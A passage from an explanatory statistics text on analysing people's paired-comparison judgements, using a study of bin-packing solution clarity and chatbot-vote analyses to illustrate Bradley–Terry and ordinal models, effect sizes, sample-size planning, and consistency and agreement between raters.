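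Counting wins also ignores which option lost. A win over London counts the same as a win over Stockholm, the least popular of the six. This matters little when every pair is compared equally often, but the counts can mislead when some options are compared more often with unpopular ones.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each option a score, $u$. The probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores:

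$$P(\text{A beats B}) = L(u_A - u_B), \qquad L(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In the survey, 186 students preferred London to Paris and 91 preferred Paris, so the odds were about 2 to 1. Taken alone, this result implies a gap of $\ln(186/91)$, or 0.71. The model's six scores are the ones that best fit all fifteen comparisons together. The model is much like Thurstone's method but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

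*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single ranking is possible only if a chain of comparisons connects all the options. The packings don't meet this condition, because participants only compared packings of the same instance and nothing connects packings of different instances. The program also drew most pairs separately for each participant, so few people judged any given pair. Scoring every packing would mean estimating a very large number of scores from 1,668 answers.

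### Scoring properties instead

The solution is to build each score from measured properties. If $x_{A1}$ is the first property of packing A, $x_{A2}$ the second and so on, then

$$u_A = \beta_1 x_{A1} + \beta_2 x_{A2} + \dots$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a logistic regression on differences:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = L\big(\beta_1(x_{A1}-x_{B1}) + \beta_2(x_{A2}-x_{B2}) + \dots\big).$$

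Every judgement helps to estimate the same few coefficients, and the model can make predictions about packings that nobody has judged. But this requires assuming that two packings with the same measurements are equally clear.

The coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios. Raising a property's difference by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{\beta}$, so a coefficient of −0.314 multiplies them by 0.73.

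Each coefficient depends on which other properties are in the model. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, show how much this can matter. They analysed 137,113 votes from a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Their model keeps a score for each of 116 chatbots and adds the differences in formatting. This table gives the increase in the odds of winning for each extra standard deviation of a feature:

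| Feature | Alone in the model | With four other formatting features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Answers with headers tend to have lists and bold text too, so when a model includes only one of these features, the estimate for that feature also reflects the effects of the others. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to the model, the figure for bold text fell again, to 11.0%.

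Adding controls does not always make an estimate more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues note that a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove some real quality. Similarly, if greedy-like packings are easier to follow partly because they look diagonal, the packing study's diagonal control removes that part from the estimated heuristic effect.

### Strength of preference

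The logistic model treats "slightly right" and "definitely right" as the same answer. An ordered model keeps them apart by imagining a hidden leaning towards the right-hand solution and three thresholds that divide it into four answers. Christensen, in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*, describes the software that Pegler and colleagues used for this. If the answers run from 1 (definitely left) to 4 (definitely right), and $d_k$ is the right solution's value of property $k$ minus the left one's, then

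$$P(\text{answer} \le j) = L(\theta_j - \beta_1 d_1 - \beta_2 d_2 - \dots).$$

The packing model sets its three thresholds at $c-s$, $c$ and $c+s$, so it has only two more parameters than a model without an intercept. The centre $c$ can account for a general tendency to favour one side.

Cattelan's survey shows how well such a model can fit. An ordered model with "no preference" as the middle answer predicts that 61% of students will choose London over Paris, 11% will have no preference and 28% will choose Paris. The actual shares were 61%, 9% and 30%.

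The ordered model assumes that a property changes the odds by the same factor at every threshold. If disorder on the right-hand side lowers the odds of "definitely right" by 31%, it must also lower the odds of choosing right at all by 31%. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, disorder made people avoid strong answers but rarely changed which side they chose. Christensen's software can relax the assumption, but the published packing model does not.

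### Differences between people

The last addition lets people differ. For participant $i$, the model becomes

$$P(\text{answer} \le j) = L\big(\theta_j - b_{i0} - (\beta_1 + b_{i1})d_1 - (\beta_2 + b_{i2})d_2 - \dots\big).$$

Here $b_{i0}$ is the participant's own tendency to choose one side, and $b_{i1}$ is how much more or less than average they respond to the first property. The model assumes that these numbers follow normal distributions around zero and estimates how widely they spread, instead of estimating them freely for each person.

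Someone who strongly favours sorted displays will show that preference repeatedly across 23 judgements. A model without terms for individual participants would treat these as 23 independent pieces of evidence about people in general, so its confidence intervals would be too narrow.

When researchers know why people differ, they can include the reason in the model. In Cattelan's example, students who spoke Italian were more likely to choose Milan. Researchers can't include a person's trait, such as age, on its own, because it is the same for both options and cancels out. It can only change how much a property of the options matters. Pegler and colleagues considered such combinations of traits and properties, including whether self-reported problem-solving skill changed the effect of complexity, but the model they selected includes none.

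### What the packing choices show

These odds ratios and coefficients refer to pairs that are one standard deviation apart:

| Property | Exploratory odds ratio (95% interval) | Confirmatory odds ratio (95% interval) | Confirmatory coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic-related complexity | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.77) | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.83) | −0.314 |
| Compositional complexity | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.95) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.90) | −0.234 |
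| Visual-order complexity | 0.59 (0.51 to 0.68) | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.77) | −0.371 |
| Diagonal dissimilarity (control) | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | −0.031 |

All three predictions held in the confirmatory study. People tended to choose the packing that was closer to the greedy one, had the lower compositional score and was displayed more tidily, and each effect remained when the model included the other two. The weakest effect was 3.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

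The order of the three effects is much less certain. The strongest, visual order, and the weakest, composition, differ by 0.137, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if their estimates are roughly uncorrelated. A proper test requires the covariance between the estimates, which is why Cattelan recommends publishing the full covariance matrix or a compact substitute.

The diagonal control had a reliable effect in the exploratory study but not in the confirmatory one. This alone doesn't prove that the two studies disagree, because a small change in an estimate can make it lose significance. The two coefficients (−0.216 and −0.031) are about 2.1 standard errors apart. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100. With four properties to compare, one such gap is weak evidence of a real change.

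The effects of heuristic distance and visual order also shrank, though by amounts that chance could easily explain. Recruitment for the exploratory study may have contributed to the shrinkage. The team added participants in six batches of 3 to 36 people and stopped when they judged that the key findings had stabilised. Researchers who can see the results before deciding whether to continue are more likely to stop when the effects look strong. The confirmatory study fixed its sample size in advance, so its estimates deserve more weight.

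Only the compositional effect grew. Recalibrating the compositional measure between the studies may have made it a better predictor, but the recalibration also changed what one standard deviation means.

### A worked prediction

The confirmatory coefficients are enough to predict a typical participant's answer. The thresholds are centred at 0.136 and spaced 1.898 apart, which puts them at −1.762, 0.136 and 2.034.

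If the two packings don't differ on any measure, the chance that the participant chooses the left one is $L(0.136)$, or 53.4%.

Now suppose that the right solution is one standard deviation simpler on all three complexity measures and equally diagonal. Each of the three differences is −1, so the coefficients add up to a push of 0.314 + 0.234 + 0.371 = 0.919 towards the right. The chance of a left answer is $L(0.136 - 0.919)$, or 31.4%, and the right solution wins 68.6% of the time. The other thresholds give the remaining answers:

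| Answer | No difference | Right solution simpler | Left solution simpler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely left | 14.7% | 6.4% | 30.1% |
| Slightly left | 38.7% | 25.0% | 44.1% |
| Slightly right | 35.0% | 43.9% | 20.9% |
| Definitely right | 11.6% | 24.7% | 5.0% |

People choose the simpler solution, which has all three properties in its favour, about 69% of the time when it is on the right and 74% when it is on the left. If its position is random, a designer could expect roughly 71% of typical users to find it easier.

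These figures describe a participant with average tendencies, not the average over all participants. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, explain that applying a curved function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the function's values. Here the difference is small. If people's tendencies are unrelated to each other, averaging over all participants lowers the 69% to about 68%.

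To predict how people would choose between Solutions 1 and 2, we also need to know how many links equal one standard deviation. Solution 1 is six links closer to the greedy packing. If one standard deviation were four links, the gap would be 1.5 standard deviations, and about 62% of people would choose Solution 1 if the side it appeared on had no effect. The two packings are nearly tied on composition and, when displayed the same way, exactly tied on visual order, so those measures would barely change the prediction.

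### Why the explained share looks so small

Pegler and colleagues report a marginal $R^2$ of 0.083. Nakagawa and colleagues define this as the share of variance that the measured properties explain. (The conditional $R^2$, which also counts differences between participants, is 0.201.) For the packing model,

$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{V_{\text{properties}}}{V_{\text{properties}} + V_{\text{people}} + \pi^2/3}.$$

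These variances describe the hidden leaning, not the answers. The last term, about 3.29, is the variance of the logistic distribution, which represents the unpredictable part of each judgement. It is the same in every model of this kind, however well the model fits. The two published figures imply that the properties contribute about 0.34 and differences between people about 0.49. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* notes that when people differ in how they respond to a property, as they do here, the variance due to people changes from pair to pair, so a single figure has to be an average.

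A variance of 0.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.58, so when the properties favour one packing by that much, 64% of typical participants will choose it. The $R^2$ of 0.083 is not the share of choices that the model predicts correctly. For an $R^2$ of 0.5, the 64% would have to rise to 86%, even with no differences between people, and few design choices produce that much agreement.

The properties have clear effects across many people, but individual answers remain hard to predict. A model based only on the overall shares of the four answers would give the actual answer a geometric mean probability of 26.8% over all judgements. The published log-likelihood of −2101.4 corresponds to 28.4%.

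Zilinskas and colleagues found the same pattern with far more data. Adding length and language to a model that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%, although several of the added features had clear effects. They measured accuracy on the same votes they used to fit the model, so the gain on new votes could be even smaller.

Like the odds ratios, the $R^2$ depends on the mix of pairs. Random pairs alone would probably give a lower figure, because $V_{\text{properties}}$ would be smaller.

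### What the model leaves out

The packing model lets effects vary by participant but not by problem instance, so an apparent effect may reflect the particular instances used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates this risk with a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The region may be responding to something about those six words. To conclude that it responds more to nouns than to verbs in general, a researcher has to treat the words as a sample and allow for variation between them. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes the usual remedy, crossed random effects, which estimate variation between participants and between items at the same time.

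The main concern in the packing study is that everyone saw the same instance in the three coherence trials. People might have preferred one of its packings for a reason the study didn't measure, or closeness to the greedy rule might matter more in that instance than in others.

The software allows crossed effects, according to its manual, *Regression Models for Ordinal Data (2024)*, so the team could have tried to include variation between instances. The estimate might have been unstable, though, because most instances had so few judgements. A simpler check would be to refit the model without the coherence trials and see whether the coefficients change.

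The chatbot analysis, by contrast, gives every chatbot its own score but treats all votes as independent. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals can't account for people who voted repeatedly.

Another limitation comes from how Pegler and colleagues selected their model. They compared candidates using the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln(\text{likelihood}),$$

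where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worthwhile. If one model beat all others by more than 2 points, the team chose it. Otherwise they chose the simplest of those within 2 points of the best.

This rule discourages needless complexity, but the reported intervals were calculated as if the selected model had been the only candidate. That matters little for the three main effects, which the team had preregistered and which are many standard errors from zero. It matters more for omitted terms, such as the one that allowed the heuristic effect to depend on how close the greedy packing came to the best possible score. The data didn't justify including that term, but this doesn't show that people value closeness to a poor greedy packing as much as closeness to a good one.

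The candidates also left out interactions between the complexity measures, so the model just adds up their separate effects. If a greedy packing is easy to recognise only when the display is sorted, as may be the case, the two properties together would have a larger effect than that sum. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairings of their five formatting features and found no interaction that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but that is weak evidence about packings.

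### How many judgements are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people prefer greedy-like packings at all. The simplest test asks whether the share who choose them differs from 50%. If the true share is $p$, the number of independent judgements needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.842 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real preference of this size in 80% of attempts. Detecting a 60% preference takes 194 judgements, and detecting a 55% preference takes 783. Halving the preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

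The packing effects lie in this range. For pairs one standard deviation apart on a single measure, with no lean toward either side, the coefficients predict that 58% will choose the packing closer to the greedy one, 56% the one with simpler composition and 59% the more orderly one. Detecting these preferences separately would take roughly 320, 580 and 230 independent judgements. Graded answers carry some extra information, so an ordered model might need slightly fewer.

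Repeated answers from one person are not independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two answers from the same person, and $m$ the number of answers each person gives. Then $N$ judgements are worth only

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 23 judgements each, even a small correlation is costly:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Worth of one person's 23 judgements | People needed to detect 60% | People needed to detect 55% |
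| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23 | 9 | 35 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 18 | 72 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 27 | 109 |

The packing estimates imply a $\rho$ of about 0.02 for pairs one standard deviation apart in heuristic-related complexity, and about 0.07 for pairs two standard deviations apart. The correlation grows because differences in taste between people have more effect when the packings differ more. Pairs that are far apart in complexity therefore make preferences easier to detect, but they also make each person's answers more repetitive.

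Each extra trial per person adds less information than the last. If $\rho$ is 0.10, one person's answers can never give more information than 10 independent judgements, however long the session, whereas recruiting more people has no such limit.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to comparisons of AI models. Its formula is slightly simpler and gives 196 and 785 judgements for the two cases above. Among 34 pairs of chatbots that had each received at least 200 votes on the website Chatbot Arena, 26 judgements were enough to detect the typical winner's lead at 90% power. But the typical pair needed 506 among the six pairs within 10 percentage points of an even split. Lee concludes that an inconclusive comparison often reflects too few judgements and shouldn't count as evidence that two options are equally good.

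Lee also recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the size of the preference. In one example, 56% of 50 people prefer one chatbot, which implies that the full study needs about 731 judgements. But an estimate from such a small pilot is imprecise. The 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study could need fewer than 70 judgements or many thousands. It would be safer to decide in advance what size of preference would matter in practice and plan for enough judgements to detect it.

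The number of people needed also depends on the material they compare. Lee found that preferences varied less from prompt to prompt in a benchmark with a fixed set of questions than on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own. The benchmark's comparisons tended to be easier to settle, but Lee warns against using its margins to plan a study of open-ended use. Similarly, a packing researcher who used extreme pairs to plan a study of random pairs would recruit too few people.

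Lee's check on correlated answers treats all judgements as a single group. In that case, a correlation of 0.001 makes a 55% preference impossible to detect with 90% power, however many judgements there are. Lee found almost no correlation among votes on the same prompt, because prompts on Chatbot Arena hardly ever repeat. A packing study that showed everyone the same instance would have a much bigger problem with correlation. It would need more instances to show whether a preference holds for packings in general, because adding participants would only make the estimate for that one instance more precise.

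## How far people agree with themselves and with each other

Individual choices between packings are hard to predict. This may be because people have no settled preferences and would answer differently another day, or because their preferences are settled but differ from person to person. A better model could predict settled preferences, but no model can predict answers that people make up on the spot. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking how often each person gives the same answer when asked again and how often different people agree.

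### Three packings, eight patterns

Answers are transitive if they fit a single order. Take three optimal packings of the same instance, P, Q and R. A participant who finds P easier than Q, and Q easier than R, should also find P easier than R. If they choose R over P, their answers form a cycle, and no ranking can reproduce them. Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways:

| P or Q? | Q or R? | P or R? | Order, easiest first |
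| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Q | P | P, Q, R |
| P | Q | R | None (cycle) |
| P | R | P | P, R, Q |
| P | R | R | R, P, Q |
| Q | Q | P | Q, P, R |
| Q | Q | R | Q, R, P |
| Q | R | P | None (cycle) |
| Q | R | R | R, Q, P |

Only two of the eight patterns are cycles, so someone who tosses a coin for every answer is transitive 75% of the time.

In the packing study's coherence trials, 64 of 73 participants (88%) gave transitive answers in the confirmatory study, and 58 of 71 (82%) did in the exploratory one. If everyone had guessed at random, about 55 and 53 would have done so. Random guessing would produce at least 64 less than 1% of the time, but it would produce at least 58 about one time in eight, so the exploratory result doesn't rule out that everyone was guessing on these three trials.

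Pegler and colleagues do not estimate how many participants guessed, but the share can be roughly estimated by assuming that some guessed on all three trials and the rest always followed one order. Only guessers would then produce cycles, and a quarter of them would, so the share of guessers is four times the share of participants with cycles. That gives 4 × 9/73, or about half, in the confirmatory study and 4 × 13/71, or nearly three quarters, in the exploratory one. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few cycles, with 95% intervals of about 26% to 87% and 44% to 100%. Guessing does not imply carelessness here, because a careful person who found the three packings equally clear could not answer "equal".

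The same data also fit the opposite assumption, that nobody guesses but everyone sometimes answers against their own order. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, point out that one such error can turn a transitive set of answers into a cycle. If someone's order is P, Q, R, a single error creates a cycle only if it is on P against R. An error on P against Q gives the order Q, P, R, which looks just as consistent.

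Suppose the three packings are evenly spaced on each person's scale of clarity, with the same logistic noise as in the packing model. The confirmatory rate is then consistent with people picking the clearer of two neighbouring packings 74% of the time, and the clearer of the two extremes 89% of the time. About half of them would contradict their own order at least once, but only 12% would produce a cycle.

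The direction of the cycles can also help show whether they are random errors. Schmidt and Stolpe asked 98 economics students to compare health prospects that combined a risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days with migraine. They had adjusted the prospects so that random errors would produce both possible cycles about equally often. A clear surplus of one would have suggested that some people really have circular preferences. Six students gave a cycle in one set of three prospects, split 5 to 1 between the two directions, and eight gave a cycle in another set, split 6 to 2. Both splits could easily be chance. People might judge packings in circles if a different property stood out in each pair. Pegler and colleagues report only the total number of cycles, so we can't tell whether one direction was more common.

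### Why the coherence rate is not a ceiling

Pegler and colleagues treat the two coherence rates, 0.877 and 0.817, as ceilings on the variance that the packings' properties could explain. The marginal $R^2$ is far lower, at 0.083 in the confirmatory study and 0.13 in the exploratory one. They conclude that much of the remaining variation may have systematic causes.

That may be true, but comparing the coherence rate with the marginal $R^2$ doesn't support it. The coherence rate is the share of people who pass a yes-or-no test, whereas the marginal $R^2$ is a share of variance. If everyone guessed, no property could explain any variance, so the true ceiling on the marginal $R^2$ would be 0, but the coherence rate would still be about 0.75.

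The assumption of evenly spaced packings allows a rough conversion. In the confirmatory study, it implies a gap of about 1.03 between neighbours in the hidden leaning, and twice that between the extremes. The average squared gap over the three pairs is 2.11, and the noise has a variance of 3.29, so the ceiling is

$$\frac{2.11}{2.11 + 3.29} \approx 0.39.$$

The same calculation gives a limit of 0.21 for the exploratory study. These limits include each person's own stable tastes, so they should be compared with the conditional $R^2$, which was 0.20 in the confirmatory study and 0.29 in the exploratory one. The exploratory model therefore exceeds its supposed limit. This can happen because the $R^2$ covers all the pairs, while the limit comes from a single set of three packings, which the team chose for their wide range of compositional complexity. Three trials are too few to set a limit for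 the rest.

### Asking the same question twice

A more direct check is to show people the same pair again later with the sides swapped. Someone who guesses gives the same answer twice 50% of the time. Someone who has an 80% chance of choosing one particular packing repeats their answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). People who always press left would look perfectly reliable if the sides stayed the same, but with the swap they contradict themselves on every repeat.

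Animal researchers take the same precaution. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) offered mice and macaques pairs of drinks, then repeated every test with the positions switched.

The packing study has no exact repeats, only reordered copies, but a study of chatbot answers suggests that weak preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that did or didn't draw on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of all pairs, in 74% of the 46 where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap between strong and weak preferences could be chance. If weak preferences are also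 less stable for packings, this would affect the two thirds of confirmatory answers that were "slightly".

A repeated comparison should come after a delay, because people who remember their first answer may simply give it again. This effect might be large. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked people to explain their earlier choices between app screens and let them change their minds. People kept 93% of their choices, even though the group had split almost evenly on these pairs. Because the earlier choice was on the screen, this result is only weak evidence of whether they would have made it again unprompted. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which people judged the similarity of two texts again after a substantial delay and with the order reversed. Their judgements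 stayed highly stable.

People can give perfectly stable answers without judging what the researcher has in mind. Repeating a question can reveal unstable answers, such as those of one person in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) who rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But it cannot reveal that someone always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Likewise, a participant who always takes "easier to understand" to mean "neater" will pass every repeat and every transitivity test. To find such people, researchers have to ask participants how they understood the question.

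### More triples

Someone who guesses has a 75% chance of giving transitive answers for one set of three packings, but only a 42% chance of doing so for all of three separate sets and a 6% chance for all of ten. Using several instances would also show whether people order packings by the same properties each time.

People whose choices among three options are transitive may still rank other versions of those options differently. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people compared ways of dividing a budget, in several groups of three. Of them, 69 were transitive in every group, but only 26 kept the same order from one group to the next. The packing study used only one set of three, so it can't show whether the same is true of packings.

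Researchers can also get many triples from one larger set. Seven packings make 21 pairs and contain 35 triples. The usual summary is Kendall's coefficient of consistency, which *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels to appear beside points, defines as

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the number of cycles of three in a person's answers and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. With seven packings, $T_{\max}$ is 14. A guesser produces 8.75 cycles on average, for a $\zeta$ of about 0.38, and anyone well above that has at least a rough order. The coefficient doesn't start at zero for guessers, so researchers should report the value expected from random answers beside it, which the packing study did not do for its coherence rate.

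### Agreement between people

Someone can rank things consistently in an order that nobody else shares. Pfefferle and colleagues showed 48 people all 21 pairs from seven mostly pleasant pictures, such as a sunset, flowers and a house, and asked which picture in each pair gave them more positive feelings. The measure of intransitivity was only 4.4%, but disagreement between people was 63%, on a scale where 0% means that everyone agrees and 100% means an even split on every pair. A coherence rate would have made these preferences look highly predictable, even though nobody could have predicted one person's choices well from the group's.

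To measure agreement, several people have to judge the same pairs. Peng and colleagues had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, with four graded answers like those in the packing study. Two people chose the same screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Strong choices matched the majority more often (78%) than weak ones (67%). Much of the disagreement was systematic. Some participants consistently wrote about readability and others about visual polish, and this difference was largely stable across separate halves of the material.

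Repeats and shared pairs are most useful together. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how well people's ratings of unfamiliar faces match their own earlier ratings and other people's. For gender, the correlation was 0.87 with their own ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so people had nearly the same standard. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so people were fairly consistent about who looks dominant, but many of their views were personal.

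Having several people judge the same pairs also lets researchers estimate a ceiling for model accuracy. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. Ten people judged each set of pairs, and the researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority of the other nine. The accuracy of those predictions is a cautious estimate of how well any model could do if it made the same prediction for everyone, and it can be compared directly with a model's accuracy. Eight of the nine language models they tested scored below this estimate on sentence pairs built to make the models disagree.

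The packing study can't provide such a ceiling, because participants saw mostly different pairs. But if its published model captures everything stable about people's choices, and the noise is normally distributed, two participants would choose the same packing only about 53% of the time, and one participant would repeat a choice about 55% of the time with the sides swapped. If a new study found that people repeated 70% of their choices, they would have stable preferences that the model misses. If two people agreed on 60% of pairs, some of those preferences would be shared, and researchers could look for other properties that explain them.

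### Who the average leaves out

Because the packing model assumes that people's responses to each property follow a normal distribution, the average and the standard deviation imply how many people lean the other way. For compositional complexity, the average coefficient is −0.234 and the standard deviation between people is 0.360. Zero is 0.65 standard deviations above the average, and 26% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The same calculation for every property gives:

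| Leaning against the predicted direction | Standard deviation between people, confirmatory | Share of people, confirmatory | Share of people, exploratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards higher compositional complexity | 0.360 | 26% | 28% |
| Towards higher heuristic-related complexity | 0.287 | 14% | 14% |
| Towards less visual order | 0.250 | 7% | 11% |
| Towards a less diagonal look (control) | 0.243 | 45% | 24% |

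These shares are population estimates, not counts of participants. They depend on assuming a normal distribution and on standard deviations for which Pegler and colleagues give no margin of error. One person's 23 judgements are also too few to say with confidence which way that person leans.

Many of the people who lean the opposite way from the average do so only slightly. About 10% would favour higher compositional complexity at least as strongly as the average person favours lower. The share is about 1% for heuristic-related complexity and close to zero for visual order. A designer can therefore sort a display with little risk of making it worse for anyone. Choosing the packing with the lower compositional score is riskier, because it would be worse for roughly one user in four.

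In the confirmatory study, the diagonal control had a negligible average effect, but people varied about as much in their response to it as to visual order. Under the model, some people like a diagonal look and nearly as many dislike it, so their preferences largely cancel out in the average.

Each average preference also covers only one complexity measure. If people's responses to the three measures are unrelated, about 59% of them (0.74 × 0.86 × 0.93) lean towards the simpler packing on all three. The model's typical participant, who prefers simplicity on every measure, would then represent only a modest majority of people.

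## Whether the preferred solution is the better understood one

If most people pick Solution 1 over Solution 2, and pick it again a week later, their preference is stable and widely shared, but it might have little to do with understanding. Even without knowing what is in the bins, they could prefer Solution 1 because it looks neat, because they have seen similar packings before, or because it is what they would have done themselves.

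Participants in the packing study never had to use the packings they judged, so their choices alone don't show whether the preferred packing was the better understood one. But the study contains some other relevant evidence, and other researchers have compared what people prefer with what they can do.

### What the greedy effect rules out

Pegler and colleagues reply to the objection that heuristic-related complexity, which doesn't depend on how the bins and items are displayed, predicted people's choices even with the diagonal control in the model. They therefore argue that the preference can't be purely superficial.

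This reply depends on the control for looks, which covers only one kind of neatness, the diagonal. In the running example, suppose the bins and items are sorted from large to small and the columns are numbered from the left. Reading down the rows, the dots are in columns 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 in Solution 1 and 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 3 in Solution 2. From row to row, the dots move a total of four columns in Solution 1 and seven in Solution 2, so Solution 1 looks smoother. Reversing the order of the bins leaves these totals unchanged but gives both packings the same diagonal dissimilarity, 10. Someone who just likes smooth patterns would still choose Solution 1, and in the model that choice would count as an effect of the greedy rule.

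Familiarity is harder to exclude, because it predicts the greedy effect and the practice problems may have made greedy packings more familiar. The feedback on those problems probably did little to teach participants the greedy rule, because when someone missed the optimum, the program displayed the first optimal packing the solver had found, whether or not it resembled a greedy one. Any familiarity with greedy packings more likely came from the participants' own attempts, or from loading cars and cupboards.

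The existing data allow a partial check. After the judgements, participants wrote about how they had judged, and Pegler and colleagues noticed frequent mentions of order, largest-first strategies and full bins. They also collected descriptions of how people had solved the practice problems. A researcher could split the participants by whether they reported packing the largest items first, then compare how strongly the two groups preferred greedy-like packings. If only the largest-first group preferred them, people would seem to be choosing what resembles their own method.

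Even with that result, the choices could still reflect understanding. A person who knows the greedy rule can rebuild Solution 1 from a short description, which makes it easier to work with. A neat display can also help, because the 30 is easier to find in a sorted list. Looks and familiarity are a problem for the measure only if they make people prefer a packing without helping them use it.

### What fast answers and eye movements add

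Pegler and colleagues also recorded how long each judgement took and where people looked. They expected faster answers when two packings differed more in complexity. These are the estimated effects of a difference of one standard deviation:

| Difference between the two packings | Exploratory study | Confirmatory study | 95% interval, confirmatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic-related complexity | 6.5% faster | 4.1% faster | 0.5% to 7.6% faster |
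| Compositional complexity | 4.0% faster | 1.6% slower | 1.5% faster to 4.9% slower |
| Visual-order complexity | 5.0% faster | 0.4% faster | 3.0% faster to 2.2% slower |
| Diagonal dissimilarity (control) | 0.9% faster | 2.9% faster | 6.0% faster to 0.3% slower |

In the confirmatory study, only heuristic-related complexity had a reliable effect. This effect was 4.1%, or about 0.3 seconds at the median answer time of 7.5 seconds. The interval around this estimate may be too narrow, because the model allowed for differences in people's overall speed but not in how much a complexity difference sped them up.

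The result is only weak evidence against the objection about looks. The estimate for the diagonal control is 2.9%, which is well within the margin of error of 4.1%, so a difference in the diagonal look might speed people up as much as a difference in closeness to the greedy rule.

The missing effects of composition and visual order are weak evidence too. A common model of decisions assumes that people gather noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. In its simplest form, with no lean towards either side, the average decision time depends on the log-odds $\ell$ of choosing the favoured option:

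$$\frac{\text{time with a preference}}{\text{time with no preference}} = \frac{\tanh(\ell/2)}{\ell/2}.$$

The coefficients for choices in the confirmatory study were between 0.23 and 0.37 in absolute value. With coefficients of this size, the formula predicts that people answer only 0.5% to 1.1% faster when packings are one standard deviation apart than when they don't differ, and about 2% to 4% faster when they are two standard deviations apart. The intervals in the table are too wide for effects this small to be detected reliably, so composition and visual order could have influenced the choices without a visible change in speed.

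A fast choice means that the comparison was easy, not that either packing was easy to understand. Each response time is measured for a pair of packings, so it can't be split into a separate time for each one. People may quickly choose the more familiar-looking of two confusing packings without understanding either. They may also hesitate for a long time between two clear packings because they see no reason to prefer one.

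Pegler and colleagues tracked people's gaze in both studies, expecting them to look longer at the more complex packing, but complexity had no reliable effect on how they divided their time between the two sides. The confirmatory analysis covered 1,600 judgements by 70 people. Webcams track gaze imprecisely, and the team points out that small differences could be lost in the variation from trial to trial. A clear result would also have been hard to interpret, since people may look at something for longer because it is difficult or because they like it. These two tendencies could also cancel out.

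### When people judge finished routes

Researchers studying the travelling salesperson problem can check people's judgements against a correct answer because they know the length of each tour. In the studies below, participants saw completed tours through a set of points. In most of these studies, researchers asked about length or beauty, not clarity, but the results still show how people use a solution's appearance to judge it.

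In Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022), *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, 120 people saw four tours of the same points at a time and tried to pick the shortest. The tours had between 30 and 70 points and came from four standard computer heuristics. People were right 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A statistical model did far better using the area a tour enclosed, the number of times it crossed itself and the variation in the lengths of its lines. In a set of new examples, it labelled 373 tours as shortest and was right about 358 of them. The model had the advantage of learning from tours with known lengths, but its success means that the pictures contained enough information to find the right answer, and that people either missed these clues or gave them the wrong weight.

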